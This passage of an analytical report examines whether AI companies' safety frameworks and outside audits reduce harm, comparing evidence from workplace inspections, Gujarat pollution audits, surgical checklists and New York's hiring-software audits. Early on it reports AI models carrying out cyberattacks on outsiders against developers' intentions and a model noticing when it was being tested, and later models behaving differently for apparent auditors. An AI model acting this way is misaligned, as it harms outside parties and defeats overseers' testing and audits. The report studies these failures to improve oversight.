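Other outsiders had questioned how much companies could rely on testing before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argued for shifting the emphasis to staged deployment, live monitoring and incident handling. It noted that in about 29 percent of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests, Mythos Preview had considered whether it was being tested. The July incidents support the case for live monitoring, but the models caused harm during testing, so monitoring would have had to begin before deployment.

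### Whether the frameworks failed or worked

The frameworks were meant to find dangerous behaviour before it caused harm, and on one reading they failed. Anthropic's pre-release audit gave no warning of misalignment this severe. OpenAI saw warnings but continued. In both companies, models attacked outsiders before anyone who could intervene understood what was happening.

A defender of company frameworks could reasonably justify their thresholds by arguing that the frameworks mainly address catastrophes and none occurred. This argument is a weaker defence of how staff applied the frameworks, because the incidents involved cyberattacks and models acting against their developers' intentions, both of which the companies already considered serious. OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot".

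On the more favourable reading, disclosure and repair show the frameworks working. OpenAI stopped a research model and delayed valuable training. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts, published the most worrying one and withdrew an explanation that had made its models look better. AISI reported its own mistakes within a week of discovering them. Organisations that cared only about paperwork would have been less likely to do this.

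But the disclosures reveal different amounts about each company's process. OpenAI announced its involvement five days after Hugging Face announced the breach, by which time Hugging Face's investigators had already found traces of an OpenAI system. Even a careless company might have admitted responsibility at that point, so the announcement is weak evidence that OpenAI's framework worked. Anthropic's search is stronger evidence that it was willing to look for bad news. It notified the affected organisations itself, which suggests that they had not traced the attacks to Claude. But Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI's disclosure, and despite its framework, it had missed the January incident for months.

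It is also unclear how much the frameworks contributed to the repairs. Even without one, a company's security team would investigate a break-in and its lawyers would worry about it. A policy deserves credit if it required staff to investigate, gave somebody the authority to stop the work, or made a burdensome change more likely. OpenAI's missed warnings in May and June suggest that its escalation rules were unclear or that staff did not apply them well. Its new 30-minute rule is a more specific improvement because it specifies what responders should do when they are uncertain.

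On balance, the incidents are stronger evidence that the frameworks failed to prevent harm than that they succeeded. The companies' response is better evidence that they can learn after a hazard becomes obvious. That ability matters, but it would help much less if the first obvious sign of a hazard were a catastrophe.

According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents of this kind systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, preferably with independent researchers. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. A common log would let outsiders compare how long companies take to notice a problem and whether similar problems recur after a repair. Companies could also test the new alarms with planted incidents, without telling responders which alerts were real. If staff stopped a planted attack within the promised time, the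 company would have evidence that the repair worked without waiting for another real attack.

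## Whether certification and audits reduce harm

After the incidents of summer 2026, six AI companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the year. Researchers have not yet run a controlled study of whether auditing an AI company reduces harm. They have studied audits, inspections and safety procedures in factories, hospitals and other workplaces, and found effects that range from large to undetectable.

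### Why certified firms look safer

Comparing certified firms with uncertified ones can make a useless certificate look valuable, because careful firms are more likely to seek one. Suppose that 500 careful firms have 2 injuries a year per 100 workers and 500 careless firms have 6. Suppose also that the certificate has no effect on safety, and that 80 percent of the careful firms get one but only 20 percent of the careless firms do. The certified firms will still average 2.8 injuries per 100 workers, 46 percent fewer than the uncertified firms' 5.2.

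Government inspections can look less effective than they are. If inspectors visit the most dangerous workplaces, those will have more injuries than the rest even if the visits help. Inspections can also get credit for improvements they didn't cause, since a workplace chosen after an unusually bad year will often improve without one. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that studies can produce highly inaccurate results even when they adjust statistically for differences between inspected and uninspected workplaces.

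If a lottery decides which firms get an inspection, the comparison should be fair, because careful and careless firms should be about equally common in the inspected and uninspected groups. Where researchers can't run a lottery, they can match each certified firm with a similar uncertified one, but only on characteristics they can observe. They may also need someone independent to measure harm, because an audited firm might report less harm without causing less.

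Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, used matching to study OHSAS 18001, a voluntary workplace safety standard that requires companies to adopt certain processes and procedures. They combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with US injury data and found that workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than comparable ones.

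They then compared how injuries changed at certified workplaces and at matched uncertified ones. Suppose cases fall from 5 to 3.6 per 100 workers at certified workplaces and from 5 to 4.5 at their matches. They would attribute only the difference between 4.5 and 3.6, a 20 percent reduction, to certification. Their actual estimates were a 20 percent reduction in all injuries and illnesses and a 24 percent reduction in cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work.

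This is encouraging evidence for a standard that covers procedures, but it leaves some doubt about whether certification was the cause. A company might seek certification just after it appoints a more safety-minded manager, whose work would then look like an effect of certification. Employers also supply the injury figures, so certified companies might have changed how they record injuries.

### Inspections chosen by lottery

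California's workplace safety regulator randomly chose some of the workplaces it inspected. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but not chosen. Relative to the comparison group, injury rates fell by 9.4 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 2.1 to 17.7 percent) and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. The study found no evidence of harm to employment, sales or the firms' survival.

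A larger federal study found a weaker effect. The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, used a lottery to choose which workplaces to inspect from those with injury rates two to four times the national average. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* covers 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Being chosen for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3 percent over about four years. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7 percent of the time, so the result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

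The 3 percent figure probably understates the effect of an actual visit. Inspectors visited only about 80 percent of the chosen workplaces, and within three years they also visited 24 percent of those not chosen. Being chosen therefore raised the chance of a visit by only 56 percentage points. Dividing 3 by 0.56 gives an effect of about 5 percent per inspection. The correction is rough because visits to the comparison group tended to come later.

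In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), the same researchers, Johnson, Levine and Toffel, estimated a larger effect. Each inspection prevented an estimated 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9 percent. They also calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by better choosing which workplaces to inspect. The earlier estimate of 3 percent is stronger evidence of whether inspections work, because the researchers had committed to that analysis in advance. Together, the studies suggest that inspections prevent some injuries, but probably only a small share.

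The workplaces in these studies neither chose nor paid their inspectors, whereas companies usually choose and pay their private auditors.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996, a court in the Indian state of Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. A plant could not use the same firm for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the results were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that typically cost 40,000 to do properly, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

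Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. They took 473 plants and randomly assigned 233 to the new system, while 240 kept the old one. For plants in the new system, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
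- Independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants in the old system. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, but the colleges found that 59 percent did. Auditors had reported readings just below the limit at 73 percent of the plants, but the colleges found such readings at only 19 percent. Many auditors had apparently made up readings that would pass without looking suspicious.

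Across all pollutants, about 44 percent of the repeated readings under the old system were over the limit, but auditors had reported only about 16 percent of readings as over it. If they never reported a compliant reading as a violation, they detected roughly 35 percent of violations. The same calculation for the new system gives roughly 86 percent.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. They were more likely to report violations when someone other than the company being audited had assigned and paid them, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

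Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured it at plants in both groups, including plants that had never submitted an audit. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, or 28 percent lower according to a later summary by Duflo and colleagues. Limiting the influence of readings from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group reduces the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punished most severely.

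Those punishments included cutting off water or electricity, which the regulator had done to about one plant in ten in the year before the experiment. Honest reports gave the worst polluters a reason to clean up because the regulator was prepared to act on the reports. If it hadn't been, honest audits might have had much less effect.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped, but the researchers did not randomise them separately. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. Without repeat readings, a well-paid auditor could still accept money from the plant for a clean report, and auditors who weren't randomly assigned could still win business through a reputation for leniency. Gujarat's government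 adopted the reforms in January 2015.

### Surgical checklists that worked, then didn't

Hospitals show what can go wrong when a promising safety measure becomes compulsory. In *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) studied a 19-item checklist meant to improve communication in surgical teams. They followed 3,733 patients at eight hospitals around the world before the checklist was introduced and 3,955 afterward. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent of patients, and complications fell from 11.0 to 7.0 percent.

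Surgical checklists spread quickly. Starting in July 2010, Ontario's health ministry made hospitals publish how often they used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. The death rate went from 0.71 to 0.65 percent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 percent, but neither change was statistically significant. The result is compatible with a reduction in deaths of up to about a fifth, but not with the near-halving in the first study.

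One explanation is that staff ticked the boxes without using the checklist properly. Ontario's hospitals reported using it in at least 98 percent of operations, but the ministry had not required formal team training. Lucian Leape, a Harvard expert on patient safety, doubted such figures, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. At a Dutch hospital that had made a checklist compulsory, staff fully completed it in only 39 percent of operations. Patients whose checklists were complete died less often, but staff may skip items in an emergency, when patients are already more likely to die. Comparisons of certified with uncertified firms have the same weakness.

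The first study may also have overstated the benefit. Staff may take more care when they know researchers are watching, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the checklist's effect from that of other changes. Journals are also more likely to publish positive results. In Ontario, complications fell significantly at six of 101 hospitals and rose significantly at three, although chance alone would produce about five significant changes. A report from one of the six could have made the checklist look like a success. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 checklist studies, found mixed results.

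Ontario's ministry published how often hospital staff said they had used the form, which was the number hospitals could most easily improve. In Gujarat, the colleges measured the pollution, and an auditor who reported false readings could lose money. If Gujarat's regulator had counted completed audits instead, the old system would have looked almost as good as the new one, since similar shares of plants submitted reports under both.

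An audit can be useful even when the client pays for it. Companies choose and pay their own certifiers under OHSAS, yet the OHSAS study suggests that certification reduced injuries. Companies that adopt a standard voluntarily may want the procedures to work, whereas many plants in Gujarat wanted only a clean report. When the client prefers good news and nobody repeats the measurements, an audit can miss most of what it is meant to find.

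### New York's audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to obtain an independent audit every year and publish the results. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law, calls it the first in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. The audits cover only differences in outcomes by race and gender.

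Few employers published an audit. By September 2024, about 25 companies had filed audits and the city had taken no enforcement action, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Gerchick et al. (2025) searched for every public audit up to early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies had a public audit.

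That 2 percent is not a compliance rate, because the law may not apply to many of the other employers. It covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions. Jacob Metcalf, who co-wrote a study of the law, said this gave employers "almost unlimited discretion" to decide whether it applied to them, according to NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024). An outsider usually can't tell whether an employer with no published audit is breaking the law, has decided its tool is exempt, or doesn't use such a tool.

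In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported on New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. The comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

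The city struggled most when an employer had not disclosed its use of AI or posted an audit, according to a comptroller's newsletter that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) republished. An employer that ignored the law completely could therefore be harder to catch than one that published a poor audit. The city agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

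The law may still have changed behaviour. Columbia News Service reported that some employers had stopped using the tools even without enforcement. That could have reduced or increased discrimination, depending on whether the software was more or less biased than the people who replaced it, and counting audits can't show which happened.

### The auditors AI companies have agreed to hire

Six companies signed the White House's voluntary accord on AI safety on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines they later accepted. By the end of December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. Minimum internal standards should follow by 31 January 2027, when each company also aims to have held a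 meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

A company could meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what makes an assessor independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that designed its safety controls to audit them, or ask for an audit that leaves out its largest risks.

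Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes laws that Illinois, California and Virginia passed in 2026. Illinois requires developers of the most capable models to have an independent audit every year, and sets rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results. California is setting up working groups to write standards for auditors. It is also creating a state register, and only auditors on it may offer or conduct AI audits. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license auditors.

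Companies can also seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Like OHSAS 18001, it covers an organisation's policies, responsibilities and procedures, and does not set a maximum level of danger for a model. The fall in injuries under OHSAS makes it plausible that certification could help. But AI catastrophes, unlike workplace injuries, are not common enough for managers to learn from, and companies have no long-established ways to prevent them, as they do for many injuries.

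Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a more detailed system with four assurance levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. Level 1 matches the best current practice. At level 2, the auditor sees more private information than at level 1, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the risks from the whole organisation. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At level 4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4.

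These levels would stop a company from presenting a brief review as a thorough investigation. The levels depend largely on what auditors can see and how much they accept without checking, not on how many hazards they find. Auditors with more access should find more hazards, but somebody would have to test that, for example by planting hazards for them to find.

| Scheme | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who re-checks the findings |
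|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | Plant | Plant | Almost nobody |
| Gujarat, new system | Lottery | Central fund | Engineering colleges, for 20 percent of readings |
| New York hiring law | Employer | Employer | City reviews that missed most possible violations |
| White House accord | AI company | AI company | No rule |
| Illinois law | Developer arranges the audit | Probably the developer | No known programme of repeat tests |
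| California register | Company, from registered auditors | Probably the company | Standards still to come |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Company | Company | Accreditation bodies supervise certifiers |
| Proposed assurance levels | Company, with rules against shopping for a lenient auditor | Alternatives to company payment to be explored | A proposed body to oversee auditors |

None of the AI schemes combines an auditor chosen by someone other than the company, funding from outside the company, and routine repetition of the auditor's tests. The proposal by Brundage and colleagues comes closest. It would have auditors disclose financial ties and wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies, and a non-profit body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

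Gujarat's experience suggests that the oversight body could matter more than the other rules. Under the old system, auditors could work for one plant only for a limited time and could be banned for dishonesty, but hardly anyone checked their readings. An oversight body that read auditors' reports but never repeated their tests might also miss false results.

### Independence after the auditor arrives

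Companies may influence auditors through social ties as well as money. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports critics' concerns that this could make auditors less impartial. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, expects auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with a company's staff to become reluctant to criticise friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the plan a recipe for "cultural capture".

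Chiodo thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents, since a million files can be as useless as none. But the contact that helps an auditor understand a company can also make the auditor less willing to embarrass it. METR's employee-like access to Anthropic involves the same trade-off. A company could reduce the problem by letting one audit team work closely with its staff and having a second team, with no such contact, repeat some of the tests.

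A model might also respond differently to auditors. Krywko reports that Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, varied who the user appeared to be while keeping the task the same. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be an AI company employee. Similarly, plants in Gujarat could run their pollution controls for an audit because auditors arranged their visits in advance. The colleges avoided this problem by arriving unannounced.

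Many people who comment on AI auditing could gain from more of it. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance. Chiodo says he has audited about 30 AI companies, and Edwards directs a consultancy. *Frontier AI Auditing* has authors from two evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, and from the AI Underwriting Company, which works on AI insurance, although the paper notes that neither they nor their employers necessarily endorse every claim. The Transparency Coalition is an advocacy group that helped shape some of the laws it describes.

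These interests don't make their criticisms wrong. Anyone can check Desai's point about missing definitions by reading the accord. But auditors also benefit from qualification rules that keep out competitors, and from a general belief that audits make AI safer. Checking their claims that these rules and audits improve safety requires outcome data, which the AI industry does not yet have.

### A trial of AI auditing

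A trial that compared whole AI companies would be too small. If researchers randomly assigned three of the accord's six companies to a new audit system and left three with the old one, they could divide the companies in only 20 ways. Even if the new system had no effect, the three companies using it would have the three best records one time in 20, and any result short of that would be weak evidence.

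Hiring software is a better place to start because many more companies use it. New York City could run a trial in the following way:

1. The city lists every employer that says it uses a covered tool, along with others that seem likely to use one, and divides them by lottery.
2. Employers in one group choose and pay their own auditors, as they do now. Each employer in the other group gets a randomly assigned auditor, whom the city pays a flat fee from a common fund.
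3. Every auditor saves the version of the tool and the data used. In the second group, a separate team repeats a random 20 percent of the audits, and accurate auditors earn more.
4. At the end, the separate team repeats a sample of audits from both groups without knowing which group each came from.
5. Researchers compare how often auditors wrongly gave a clean result, whether employers changed their tools, and whether hiring became fairer. The last comparison covers every employer in the lottery, including those that never filed an audit.

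In Gujarat, the new system cut false reports of compliance from about 29 to 6 percent of readings. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that large, researchers would need about 40 audits in each group. If the true effect were half as large, they would need about 210 in each. New York had 116 public audits by November 2024, enough for the smaller trial but not the larger one. Researchers would need more audits if many covered similar tools or came from the same few auditors.

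Choosing whom to inspect by lottery need not add much cost if a regulator can't inspect everyone. The workplace safety studies used lotteries that regulators were already running and existing injury records. A city that used a lottery to choose which employers to investigate could learn whether its investigations work while it enforced the law.

For the most capable models, researchers could randomise individual claims instead of companies. Outsiders could choose 20 checkable claims from each of the six companies, such as that a monitor covers every training run or that a test environment has no internet access. A lottery would assign half of the 120 claims to auditors the companies hired and half to auditors from a common pool. A third team would then check all of them. If only one claim in ten were false, each group would contain about six false claims, too few for a reliable comparison.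 To get more, researchers could add known faults, for instance by switching off a monitor in a copy of the system.

This version would measure how accurate audits are, not how many catastrophes they prevent. It would also cover only claims that someone can check, which for now excludes claims about whether a model would try to escape human control.

AI companies could reasonably object to opening their systems to a randomly chosen auditor, who might lack the right skills, work for a competitor or leak information that helps attackers. Each company could approve a pool of auditors in advance and reject anyone with a specific conflict, as long as it could not choose among those who remained. Companies might still approve only lenient auditors, so a regulator should set the minimum qualifications and publish every rejection with its reason.

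Another objection is that such a trial could take two years, as the one in Gujarat did, and the models would change before it ended. That matters less when testing auditors than when testing a model, because auditors' reasons to please a paying client will probably change more slowly than the models they examine.
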